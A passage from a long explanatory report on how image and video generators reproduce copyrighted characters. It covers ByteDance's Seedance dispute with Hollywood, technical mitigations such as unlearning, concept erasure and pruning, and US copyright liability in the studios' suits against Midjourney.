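ByteDance added safeguards to its Seedance video model under pressure from the film industry. It launched version 2.0 on 6 February 2026, initially for limited testing in China, according to Ynet News' *China delivers another ‘DeepSeek moment’*. Clips soon spread worldwide, including one of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt and others featuring Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob SquarePants.

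Disney and Paramount Skydance sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters over Seedance 2.0 (Ars Technica, *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”*, 2026). Disney's lawyer called the model a "virtual smash-and-grab" of the company's intellectual property, according to The Decoder. ByteDance replied that the clips came from pre-launch testing and that it had blocked the use of real people's likenesses. By 16 February, it had promised to "strengthen current safeguards" (AFP, *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims*, 2026).

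The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, sent ByteDance its own cease-and-desist letter on 20 February. The letter alleged "pervasive and widespread infringement" and was the association's first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). VideoAge International reported that the letter also covered ByteDance's image model, Seedream 5.0 Lite. The association wanted measures it could verify, but ByteDance had not explained what it would change, as the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) noted in March.

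ByteDance then reportedly postponed a global launch planned for mid-March while its engineers added safeguards. According to The Decoder, paying users in China complained that the new filters caused trouble even with harmless prompts. The base-rate example would lead us to expect this, though ByteDance has not published a false alarm rate. An international release had begun through CapCut by 26 March, according to the OECD's *ByteDance Deploys AI Video Generator Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Concerns* (2026).

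Seedance 2.5 followed on 31 July. In August, Deadline reported research in which the model blocked attempts to copy Hollywood material, according to a summary in WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*. The claim is hard to assess because the summary doesn't include the researchers' names, the prompts or the success rate. It also refers to "efforts to steal" intellectual property, which suggests that the testers deliberately asked for protected material. A model could block most such requests and still produce protected characters in response to vague ones. In October, VN.ai reported that Seedance 2.5 had produced at least one protected character without being given the character's name.

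On 17 August ByteDance and the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding that describes a "shared framework to maintain strong guardrails" on image and video models, according to Social Media Today. TheWrap reported in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* that the agreement covers models offered through TikTok, its US joint venture, CapCut and the creative service Dreamina. The MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, said in a statement that the two sides would continue working to "further fortify those guardrails" (PetaPixel, *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights*, 2026).

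TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) adds that ByteDance made changes in response to MPA feedback, and that the MPA describes the new guardrails on its website. The news reports name the services and models covered, but give no detection rate, false alarm rate or results for prompts that name no character. They also leave unclear who will test the filters and how ByteDance will treat parody. The MPA represents film studios, so the agreement may do little for the owners of other characters that vague prompts can return, such as Nintendo or an independent illustrator.

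### Sora and the choice of default

Which characters a filter has to block depends on whether owners must opt out or opt in. When OpenAI launched its video model Sora 2 in September 2025, owners who did not want their characters in it had to opt out. Users soon made whole episodes of *South Park* from text prompts, according to *Hollywood Just Blocked ByteDance's Seedance 2.0*, a post by the video AI vendor VO3 AI. Within days OpenAI said it would move towards an opt-in system, in which owners would have to agree before users could generate their characters.

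Under an opt-out system, owners give the service a list of characters to block. Under an opt-in system, the service has a list of characters to allow, and its filter must recognise every other protected character without a complete list. This is especially difficult with vague prompts, because the model can produce a character that neither the user nor the service has heard of.

OpenAI closed Sora's consumer app seven months after launch, which left little time to see how well the new policy worked. Activant Capital's *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* (2026) attributes the closure to cost. The app reportedly cost $15 million a day in computing and had earned $1.4 million in total from in-app sales.

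## Changing the training data or the model

Rewriting and filtering don't change the model, so it can still draw Mario whenever a safeguard fails. A developer can instead try to train a model that never learns to draw him, or alter a trained model so that it stops drawing him.

### Training on licensed pictures

The most direct approach is to train only on pictures whose owners allow it. For *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) collected about 67 million pictures with Creative Commons licences from the photo-sharing site Flickr. These licences let anyone reuse a work on stated conditions, and those for about 26 million of the pictures allow commercial use. The largest CommonCanvas model did about as well as Stable Diffusion 2 in human ratings, after training on less than 3% as much data.

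Few of the pictures had usable captions, so the researchers used BLIP-2, a model that describes images, to write new ones. It described a picture of Snoopy as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears". Given that caption as a prompt, CommonCanvas drew a dog that did not look like Snoopy. A small CommonCanvas model also failed to draw a recognisable Elsa from *Frozen*, although Stable Diffusion 2 could.

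Captions like this weaken the link between a character and its name, but if nearly every picture that fits such a caption shows the same character, the model can learn to link the caption to that character. One picture of Snoopy among thousands of pictures of other cartoon dogs will have little effect on what the model generates from the caption.

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* showed that a larger version, CommonCanvas-XL-C, can still draw recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader, Iron Man and SpongeBob. This is probably because a licence covers only the rights of the person who grants it. Someone who photographs a friend in a Spider-Man costume can license the photograph without owning the rights to Spider-Man. The paper describes the training set as free of copyrighted imagery of these characters, but it also prints a training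 picture of each one. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, had already traced CommonCanvas's Mickey to people's personal photographs of the character.

The text encoder may also contribute. Gokaslan and colleagues trained the denoising network from scratch, but models of this design usually use a pretrained encoder that learned from ordinary web pictures. Such an encoder probably represents "Spider-Man" and "a man in a red and blue costume" with similar numbers, so a prompt containing the name can lead the model to draw on training pictures whose captions never used it. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes a model that was trained only on photographs and used an encoder that had learned from text alone.

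That project also shows how hard it is to keep unwanted pictures out. Its source collection consisted of photographs, but 315 of 10,000 contained artwork, such as a tapestry or a logo. Filtering reduced this to 72. At that rate, about 72,000 of ten million photographs would still contain artwork.

The choice of source could matter more than the licence, because some kinds of pictures, such as nature photographs, seldom show copyrighted characters like Darth Vader. Open Future's *PD12M* (2024) describes a collection of 12.4 million pictures in the public domain or free of restrictions, from Wikimedia Commons, cultural heritage organisations and the nature site iNaturalist.

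The published prompts for CommonCanvas-XL-C all name the character or nearly do, so their results don't show how often the model produces a copyrighted character from a vague prompt. CommonCanvas may do better on vague prompts, because most Creative Commons photographs of plumbers presumably show real plumbers.

### Removing duplicates and whole characters

Deleting duplicates still leaves thousands of different pictures of a famous character. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) defines a much stricter kind of duplicate removal. In a "golden" dataset, at most one item may derive from each copyrighted work. The dataset could contain the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. It could contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright.

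Under this rule, one picture of Mario could stay in the training data, and a photograph of someone dressed as him would count as that one picture. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and calls one large enough to train a general model from scratch "hopeless".

A developer could also try to delete every picture of one character and retrain the model, but Bogen and colleagues point out that it is unclear where to stop. Deleting only the official pictures of Spider-Man would leave pictures of Spider-Man Halloween costumes in the training data. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form might remove the character, but it would also ruin the model.

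Retraining a large model for each complaint is prohibitively expensive. Methods that aim for a similar result without retraining from scratch are called machine unlearning. Bogen and colleagues warn that the term covers two goals, removing the influence of particular training data and suppressing particular outputs, and that achieving one does not guarantee the other.

### Erasing a concept from a finished model

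Concept erasure is a kind of unlearning that aims at outputs. Many methods choose a harmless replacement for the unwanted concept, called an anchor, and adjust the model's weights until the two produce the same result. One of these methods is Concept Ablation, which Nupur Kumari and colleagues introduced in 2023. To replace Mario with a plumber, training would reduce

average of ‖new prediction for "Mario" − old prediction for "plumber"‖²

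Both predictions are for the same noisy picture. When they match, a user who types "Mario" gets the plumber that the old model would have drawn.

The formula puts no condition on the prompt "videogame, plumber", so the model can satisfy it by changing only how it responds to the name "Mario" and still draw Mario for the generic words. A badly chosen anchor makes this worse. If the anchor is "video game plumber" and the old model draws Mario for that phrase 60% of the time, training teaches the new model to draw Mario 60% of the time when the prompt is "Mario".

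A developer could search for generic phrases that evoke a character, as He and colleagues searched for keywords, and add them to the list of things to erase. Each phrase would need an anchor that fits the words without evoking the character. For a phrase that evokes Mario, the anchor could be a tall woman in a yellow raincoat repairing a pipe in a game. Without such an anchor, the model might lose the ability to generate plumbers as well as Mario.

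Knowledge can survive the removal of a name, as a text model shows. Researchers at Microsoft altered a version of Meta's Llama 2 to make it forget the Harry Potter novels. *Risk-Aware Output Control* reports that when a question described a magical sport played on broomsticks, without naming the series, the model answered "Quaffle", one of the balls in that sport. It then attributed the game to Terry Pratchett's *Discworld*. The description did bring back a word from the novels, but this is evidence of partial forgetting at most, because the rest of the answer largely repeated details from the question.

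Erasure can also damage neighbouring concepts, because the same weights are used to draw many things. A change that removes Mario might alter his brother Luigi, or moustaches in general. *Unconsciously Forget* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some methods can erase up to 100 concepts without reducing picture quality, but that quality falls considerably as more are erased. One hundred is few for a general image model, given that the comics database used in the paper's tests lists 25,000 characters.

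### Blocking a character during training

Two methods from December 2025 are meant to avoid these problems. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz let a model learn from a picture of a protected character while blocking the features that make the character distinctive. They call this selective learning.

A language model writes two captions for each picture. For Po from *Kung Fu Panda*, the main caption is "a panda doing kung fu", and the forbidden caption describes his yellow shorts, waistband, small ears and bandaged ankles. The training program works out a gradient for each caption, which is the change in the weights that would most quickly improve the model's prediction for that picture and caption. It then subtracts from the main gradient the part that points the same way as the forbidden one:

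g_new = g_main − λ × (g_main · g_forbidden / ‖g_forbidden‖²) × g_forbidden

Finally, it rescales the result to the original length. For example, in a model with only two weights, the main gradient might be (3, 4) and the forbidden gradient (0, 2). With λ = 1, the subtraction leaves (3, 0), and rescaling gives (5, 0). This step teaches the model about kung fu pandas and, to a first approximation, nothing about Po's shorts.

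The mathematical guarantee requires λ = 1, but that made training unstable, so the researchers used 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the result in the same example is about (3.2, 3.8), which keeps nearly all of the forbidden part.

The method still reduced copying in experiments where the researchers fine-tuned a Stable Diffusion 3.5 model on frames from videos whose captions mentioned "animated" or "person". The table shows the average similarity between training pictures and generated ones, measured with SSCD, the copy detector from the memorisation studies.

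| Training pictures | Weights trained | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at a time, 80 in all | 1.7 million | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 80 | 1.7 million | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 80 | 54.4 million | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 395 | 54.4 million | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 2,413 | 108.8 million | 0.62 | 0.22 |

The improvement was greatest in the largest test, and the pictures matched their prompts slightly better than before. The prompts were the main captions, which leave out the protected features, so this is closer to a test of vague prompts than most studies of unlearning are. But SSCD can miss a character in a new pose, so a low score does not prove that Po no longer appears in the pictures.

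The method also limits only new learning. In theory, it keeps the model's ability to draw the forbidden features at its starting level, so a model that can already draw Mario will still be able to afterwards. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz recommend training first on pictures without sensitive content, which brings back the problem of the costumes.

### Pruning without a list of characters

Jin and colleagues do not tell the model what to forget. They switch off parts of the network that ordinary prompts hardly need, on the theory that copyrighted characters depend on a small and separate set of weights. Their method, UniForget, used 256 captions that GPT-4o had checked for copyrighted content. For these captions, the program looks for a set of parts to keep that minimises

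difference from the original model's pictures + β × share of the network left on

A larger β switches off more of the network. The researchers tested three settings on FLUX with prompts based on lists of anime, comics, films and celebrities. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which GPT-4o detected protected content. The last column shows FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ from real photographs (lower is better).

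| Model | Switched off | Anime | Comics | Films | Celebrities | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX schnell | 0% | 68.7% | 42.6% | 37.1% | 43.2% | 32.0 |
| Weak pruning | 6.7% | 36.5% | 28.9% | 31.7% | 32.1% | 32.1 |
| Medium pruning | 9.5% | 30.3% | 10.2% | 23.3% | 17.4% | 32.4 |
| Strong pruning | 16.3% | 16.3% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 5.3% | 38.9 |
| Strong pruning, then retraining | 16.3% | 18.2% | 11.2% | 18.5% | 7.4% | 31.5 |

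A damaged model can score well on detection simply because its images are poor. That explanation is unlikely for the last row, where a short period of retraining restored the picture quality and most of the protected content did not return.

The detection rates are less certain. A second judge, LLaVA 1.6, detected protected content in 90.5% of the original model's comics pictures, more than twice as many as GPT-4o. Its detection rate also fell with pruning, but was still a third of the comics pictures after strong pruning. How much pruning reduces image quality also depends on the prompts. On captions from LAION, even medium pruning worsened the FID from 42.1 to 50.9.

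Pruning may have an advantage over erasing names, because if it removes the parts of the model that draw Mario's face, he should appear less often whatever words lead to him. But the method is designed to preserve what the model does with neutral prompts, and "videogame, plumber" looks neutral. If a prompt like that were among the 256 captions, training would preserve the model's tendency to draw Mario. UniForget counted nudity as neutral and left it in, which shows that the method can keep unwanted content. Jin and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee the removal of any particular concept.

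Pruning may make a character harder to generate without removing him from the model. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that two earlier deletion methods mostly hid memorised pictures, and that specially adjusted inputs could still recover them.

### A mathematical limit on copying

None of these methods guarantees how seldom a character will appear. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a guarantee based on comparison with a model that never had access to the work. Call the copyrighted work C, the model trained without it safe_C, and the model that users receive p. In the strictest version, p is *k*-near access-free if, for every work C, prompt x and output y,

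log₂ [p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x)] ≤ k

No output can then be more than 2^k times as likely as it would be from the safe model. Adding up all the outputs that resemble C gives

p(resembles C | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(resembles C | x)

If a model trained without images of Mario would generate him by coincidence once in a billion pictures, a model with k = 10 could generate him at most about once in a million.

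In principle, this works very well for vague prompts. A safe model is unlikely to answer "videogame, plumber" with Mario, so a protected model could hardly ever do so either. If the user describes his cap, moustache and overalls, the safe model may draw something close to him, which loosens the limit on the protected model.

To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in half and train a model on each half. They give every possible output the lower of its two probabilities, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose one model produces painting A half the time, the other produces painting B half the time, and they otherwise behave identically. Each painting has zero probability under one of the models, so the combined model never produces either.

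The researchers tried a related version of the method on CIFAR-10, after adding many copies of two extra pictures to the training set. This version discarded any output that was much more likely under the model trained on all the data than under a model trained on one half of it. It rejected 3.5% of the pictures, and none of the 2,000 that remained was a copy. The limit was k ≈ 500, which allows an output to be 2^500 times as likely as under the safe model. The researchers argue that this limit can rule out an exact copy, because the chance of producing one by accident is smaller than 1 in 2^500. They do not extend the argument to looser resemblance, which matters for a character like Mario, who can appear in many different pictures.

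#### Where a character breaks the assumptions

The basic method assumes that each copyrighted work appears in only one training item. If a work can appear in m items, Vyas and colleagues split the data into m + 1 parts, so that at least one part doesn't contain it. A character who appears in 5,000 pictures could require 5,001 parts, each too small to train a good model.

The developer could avoid this by putting every picture of Mario in one half of the training data, but would have to find them all, including photographs of families with Mario toys in the background. If pictures of him end up in both halves, both models may answer "videogame, plumber" with similar pictures of Mario 60% of the time, and taking the lower probability then removes little. CommonCanvas illustrates a similar problem with comparing against a model that developers expect to be safe, since that model may already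 draw the character.

The definition also treats C as a single piece of content, about the size of one output. That works for a painting, but copyright protects a character across many works, so C would have to mean Mario himself and not any one picture of him.

#### Criticism and replies

Cohen proved that a model built by the splitting method can still copy a work word for word when the prompt contains only the work's ideas. The proof uses an artificial training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas. If the first half of the data contains the work, the model trained on that half responds to the description by giving the work probability 1 and every other output probability 0. Suppose the second model gives the work a probability of one in a trillion. Taking the lower probability for each output leaves one in a trillion for the work and 0 for everything else, so rescaling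 raises the work's probability to 1.

This does not contradict the original theorem, because k may vary with the prompt. Here k is about 40, which makes the limit useless for the prompt that matters. Cohen also showed that even with a small fixed k, a model can leak a little of its training data with each prompt, until a user has recovered all of it. No real developer would train a model this way, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice.

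Cohen summarises different objections from legal scholars. Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue that saying you would have copied the work from somewhere else is no defence. That applies well to Mario, because a model that never saw one picture of him may have learned what he looks like from another. Niva Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that such formulas are too strict about ideas and fair use, and too lenient when many training items share the same protected expression. Cohen replies that no one proposes to replace copyright law with a formula. A condition can still guarantee safety if it is too strict, but not if it is too lenient.

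Cohen's alternative borrows from clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product without seeing the original. It considers what a user would have produced with a model whose training data contained neither the work nor anything derived from it. If that user would have copied with probability at most β, the real model must keep the chance of copying below a chosen limit. Cohen proved that this is possible with a golden dataset and differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single item can affect the model. In the simplest case,

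chance of copying ≤ (e^ε × N + 1) × β

N is the number of copyrighted works behind the dataset, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 5, N = 20,000 and β = one in a billion, the limit is about 0.3%. If β is instead one in a million, the limit rises above 100% and guarantees nothing. The user also cannot check β. This approach could suit a company that fine-tunes a model on a small, well-documented collection, but it is of little use to the developer of a general image generator.

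### Whether to judge the model or its outputs

Unlearning researchers usually try to make an altered model match one retrained without the unwanted data. *Risk-Aware Output Control* gives three reasons why this is the wrong goal.

Similar weights do not ensure similar behaviour. When researchers changed the weights of five image-recognition models by less than 2% overall, accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points. A developer can also forge proof of unlearning by presenting a training record that omits someone's data but leads to exactly the same weights. Even a retrained model may produce unwanted outputs, as CommonCanvas-XL-C does.

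The paper proposes measuring two rates instead. When a request calls for content the model should keep, the output should pass a test of acceptability at least 1 − α of the time. When a request calls for content the model should forget, the output should fail that test at least β of the time. A developer can reach these rates by any method, including changing the weights, so the proposal is not simply an argument for filters.

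The second rate suits requests that name a character, such as SpongeBob, better than vague ones. Someone who types "videogame, plumber" wants a plumber who is not Mario, so a service would have to check separately whether the picture shows a plumber and whether it shows Mario. If 300 independent pictures from randomly chosen prompts contain no protected character, the service can be 95% confident that the true rate of pictures containing one is below about 1%.

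That confidence applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. The paper acknowledges this and points to statistical methods that allow for some change between testing and use. It also concedes that some laws restrict the use of personal data regardless of what the model produces, and recommends separate research on that problem.

### When the weights are public

The argument for changing the model is strongest for open models. Anyone who runs FLUX or Stable Diffusion on their own computer can leave out the filters and the prompt rewriter, but protection built into the weights is part of the file they download. It also lets a user who asks for a plumber get a picture instead of a refusal.

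Skilled users can undo such changes. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz taught a model to draw Po with ordinary fine-tuning on a single picture, and someone could restore Mario the same way. But a person who types "videogame, plumber" for a school poster has no reason to try, so an imperfect change could still protect most of the people who never wanted the character.

Changing the model may also help with obscure characters, which filters miss unless someone has added them to a list. UniForget needs no such list, although the judges in its tests probably missed some obscure characters too.

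No one seems to have tested whether erasure or pruning makes vague prompts return fewer protected characters. An experiment could run the same short prompts on an original open model, a version with the characters' names erased and a pruned version, all without filters. Judges should count the protected characters and check that the pictures still show what the prompt asked for, such as a plumber.

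## Who is liable for a copy the user did not ask for

Suppose a shopkeeper types "videogame, plumber" into an image generator, gets a picture of Mario and prints it on a flyer. Nintendo could sue the shopkeeper, the company that runs the generator, or both. To win in the United States, Nintendo would have to show that copyright protects Mario, that the picture copies protected parts of him, and that the defendant is legally responsible for the copying. The defendant could still avoid liability by proving fair use.

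### Whether the character is protected and copied

Federal courts in California, where Hollywood studios are suing Midjourney, decide whether copyright protects a character using a test from *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about a man who sold Batmobile replicas. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled that a protected character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities. Its traits must be consistent enough for people to recognise it whenever it appears. It must also be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression. The Batmobile passed even though its design had changed over the years, because it was always a bat-themed, high-tech car for fighting crime.

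Mario should pass easily, while a generic plumber with a wrench would fail because he is a stock figure. The test doesn't require fame, so a minor character from a regional comic can pass. If a character appears in only one drawing, it is harder to prove that the character is consistent, but the owner can still sue over copying of that drawing.

The copyright owner must prove copying, because two people who independently invent the same plumber character do not infringe each other's copyright. A shopkeeper who uses a model to make a flyer may never have seen the character that appears on it. This probably doesn't help the shopkeeper if the model learned from pictures of that character, because the image on the flyer is then not an independent creation.

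The picture must also be substantially similar to the original in its protected expression. The Ninth Circuit uses two tests to decide this. The extrinsic test objectively compares specific features, excluding any that copyright does not protect. The intrinsic test asks whether an ordinary audience would find the works similar in their total concept and feel. The recognition tests used by He and colleagues and by Hoag and colleagues are closer to the intrinsic test. Leaving out the extrinsic test matters because a viewer can recognise an allusion to Mario in a picture that takes little of his protected design.

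### Why innocence does not excuse the user

Direct infringement requires neither intent nor knowledge. In 1976, a federal court in New York held that George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord" infringed "He's So Fine", although the judge believed that Harrison had copied it subconsciously. A user who has never seen the work that a model copies is more sympathetic than Harrison, who had heard the earlier song, but the same rule applies.

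Innocence can reduce what an infringer pays. An owner who qualifies for statutory damages can normally recover $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, without proving any loss. Damages are counted per work, not per copy, so printing a thousand flyers does not multiply the award by a thousand. The maximum rises to $150,000 for wilful infringement, the amount Warner Bros. seeks from Midjourney. A court can reduce the award to $200 if the infringer did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the act was infringing. A shopkeeper who keeps handing out the flyers after a letter from Nintendo would no longer qualify for that reduction.

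What the user does with the picture also matters. Even if a court decided that the generator's operator made the picture, the shopkeeper could still be liable for printing the flyers and handing them out, because the copyright owner's rights cover both acts. Someone who deletes the unexpected Mario has done much less, and the copyright owner would have little reason to sue.

### Who made the picture

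US courts usually require "volitional conduct" for direct infringement, roughly meaning that the defendant must have caused the copying, not just owned the machine that did it. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company stored television programmes on its own servers when customers pressed a record button. A federal appeals court in New York held that the customers made those copies. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit ruled that a website's owner is directly liable only if it does more than run an automated system, such as selecting the material or instigating the copying.

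Disney and Universal seem to have written their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) with this rule in mind. The complaint alleges that Midjourney copies their characters "through its own affirmative conduct", including by selecting which works the service will store and make available, and compares the service to a "virtual vending machine".

Brooklyn Law School expects Midjourney to present itself as a passive tool that carries out users' instructions. That argument is reasonable when a user types "Batman", because the user has chosen the character, much as the cable customer chose the programme. It is much weaker when the user types "videogame, plumber", because the user chose a subject and the system supplied Mario. Similarly, a cable customer who pressed record on a nature documentary and got a Disney film would not have chosen to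 copy the film.

The service could answer that it did not choose Mario either, since its employees never saw the prompt and the result depended on learned associations and random noise. But if a court requires a deliberate choice of the particular work, nobody may count as having made the copy, an odd result for a rule meant to identify who caused the copying. The company chose the training pictures, trained the model, set the guidance and decided whether to check the output, while the user contributed only two words. The company therefore looks like the better candidate for direct liability when the prompt is vague.

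Lawyers disagree about how much responsibility a model's provider bears for its output. In Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), Robert Rosenberg contrasted Midjourney with a video platform: "YouTube didn't create the work. Midjourney created the work." Randall McCarthy argued that an output may be only a stage in a user's work, and that nobody infringes before they have finished painting. His argument fits an illustrator who will repaint the face, but it does not help someone who publishes the picture unchanged. The law also has no general exception for unfinished copies.

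### Whether the copy could be fair use

Courts weigh four factors in deciding whether an unlicensed use is fair: its purpose and character, the nature of the original work, how much of that work was taken, and the effect on the original's market. They apply these separately to training and to outputs, so a company could win on one and lose on the other.

The shopkeeper has a weak case on most of the fair use factors. The flyer is commercial, shows most of what makes Mario recognisable, and might replace a licensed picture. Parody does not help someone who did not ask for Mario. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the first factor weighed against licensing a Warhol portrait of Prince to a magazine, because that use served much the same purpose as the photograph the portrait was based on. A person who keeps an unwanted picture on a phone has a better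 argument, because they sell nothing and hardly affect the market.

Outputs from vague prompts could also affect a service's fair use argument for training. Brooklyn Law School notes that in two 2025 cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors who sued over training did not show the court outputs that reproduced their books. The legal scholar Matthew Sag told Fortune (2025) that the limit on fair use will be whether models "in their everyday operation" reproduce substantial portions of their training data. A picture that a lawyer produced by typing "Batman, screencap from The Dark Knight" is weak evidence of everyday operation, and a random sample of ordinary prompts would be much better.

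Sag also thinks the licence Disney and OpenAI announced in December 2025 is significant. When companies pay to generate a studio's characters, the studio can more easily argue that unlicensed outputs damage a real market.

### Helping someone else infringe, after *Cox*

A copyright owner can also sue a company for its part in someone else's infringement. This secondary liability takes two forms, and *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* has made one of them much harder to prove.

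Contributory liability used to apply to anyone who knew of infringing activity and induced, caused or materially contributed to it. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) reports that an appeals court stated this rule in 1971 and that lower courts followed it for more than fifty years. Cox, an internet provider, had received more than 163,000 notices about piracy by its subscribers but disconnected only a handful of those subscribers. A jury awarded $1 billion to the music companies that sued Cox.

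On 25 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the finding of contributory liability in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al*. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the new rule, under which a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways, by showing that the provider affirmatively induced the infringement or that it sold a service tailored to infringement. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have preserved other grounds for liability.

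An image generator has many lawful uses, so it would be difficult to show that the whole service is tailored to infringement. Copyright owners may do better by targeting one part of a product. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a May ruling in a case that authors brought against the chip company NVIDIA over its toolkit for building language models. They targeted scripts that allegedly only downloaded and prepared a dataset containing pirated books. The judge let the claim proceed because those scripts plausibly had no lawful use. In another case, a photographer alleged that Twitter had ignored more than 100 notices about particular pictures, and that claim was also allowed to proceed. Both judges had to assume that the allegations were true, so neither company has lost on the facts. The Twitter ruling is also somewhat hard to reconcile with *Cox*, where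 the provider had ignored far more notices, though Cox had done something to discourage piracy.

A company is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringement and a direct financial interest in it, even if it does not know about the infringement. The Supreme Court did not rule on vicarious liability in *Cox* because the appeals court had already rejected that claim. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2026) reports that a court has since treated contributory and vicarious infringement as the two recognised categories, and inducement as a theory within them rather than a separate claim.

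#### Why an innocent user weakens these claims

Both kinds of secondary liability require that someone other than the company infringed directly. If the prompt was "Batman eating a pizza", the copyright owner can name the user as the direct infringer. But a user who typed "videogame, plumber" may not have caused the copying in the sense that the volition rule requires. If so, the user did not infringe by generating the picture, and the company can't be secondarily liable for it. An owner who argues that the user merely triggered the machine is in effect arguing that the company is directly liable.

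Inducement is also hard to apply when the user did not ask for the character. An advertisement that shows Batman may encourage people to generate Batman, but a user who typed "plumber" and got Mario was not responding to it, and the service had not encouraged anyone to ask for Mario.

The shopkeeper could still infringe directly by later printing the flyers. To hold the company liable for that printing, the copyright owner would have to show that the company intended it, or that the company could supervise it and profited directly from it. This is harder to show for the printing than for a picture made on the company's own servers.

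For vicarious liability, the company's control over infringement is easier to show than its financial benefit, because it can check every picture before delivery, as many services do. The appeals court in *Cox* rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same fee whether or not they infringed. Midjourney charges $10 to $120 a month, and the studios argue that their characters attract subscribers. That may be true of people who want pictures of Batman, but someone who gets one by accident did not subscribe for it.

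A vague prompt shifts the argument from secondary to direct liability. After *Cox*, direct liability also suits copyright owners better, because it doesn't require intent.

### The studios against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on 11 June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed on 4 September. Both complaints allege direct and secondary infringement and show generated pictures beside the studios' own.

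Most of the prompts are specific. In the 29 examples that Disney and Universal present in sequence from Yoda to Shrek, almost every prompt names a character, a film or a series. The prompt "Pixar" names only a studio, and it returned Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* Only one prompt, "Superhero fight scene", does not name a character, film, series or studio, and it returned Spider-Man.

Warner Bros. Discovery's *Complaint* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle" allegedly produced Superman, Batman and the Flash. The words "classic comic book" narrow the choice considerably, since a few publishers own most of the superheroes that fit that description.

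These examples show what Midjourney could do, but not how often it did so. The complaints don't include how many times the studios' side ran each prompt or how many pictures it discarded. That frequency hardly matters for a claim about a particular picture, because one infringing copy is enough. It matters more for fair use and for deciding what a court should order Midjourney to change.

Warner also alleges that Midjourney could have prevented the copying. When Midjourney launched its video feature, it refused to animate many pictures of Warner's characters. In August 2025 it removed that restriction and advertised "fewer blocked jobs". If a court accepts this account, it would help prove that Midjourney could control its outputs, which matters for vicarious liability, and that any infringement was wilful. It is weaker evidence of inducement, because lifting a block is different from encouraging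 people to copy.

#### Midjourney's answer

Midjourney answered Disney and Universal in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Government, it said that its system learns patterns and techniques from training pictures, as an artist does, and does not repeat the pictures. It also said that it could not actively police tens of millions of users, and that the studios could have sent takedown notices.

In October, Midjourney answered Warner's lawsuit with seven defences, which Brooklyn Law School lists. They include fair use and the argument that Warner itself contributed to some of the pictures, which seems to refer to the prompts used to prepare the case. Midjourney also relies on Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects online services from damages for some of what their users do.

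Section 512 is a poor fit for vague prompts. The part Midjourney would most likely need covers material that a service stores at a user's direction, such as an uploaded video. A user who asked for a superhero battle and received Superman did not upload the image or direct anyone to store it. A notice system is also weak in practice, because the owner can complain only after finding the picture, and the next user's prompt produces a new one.

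The judge, John Kronstadt, approved an agreement to consolidate the two cases in November 2025.

The parties have since fought over Midjourney's requests for evidence of how the studios use AI themselves. In a June 2026 filing quoted in *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026), Midjourney argued that if the studios train on other people's work, that would be "powerful evidence that the relevant industry considers such conduct to be fair use". A magistrate judge had ordered the studios to produce some of this information but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. Evidence that the studios train on unlicensed work would bear mainly on whether training is fair use, and would not explain why a generic prompt should return Spider-Man.

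#### The motion on contributory infringement

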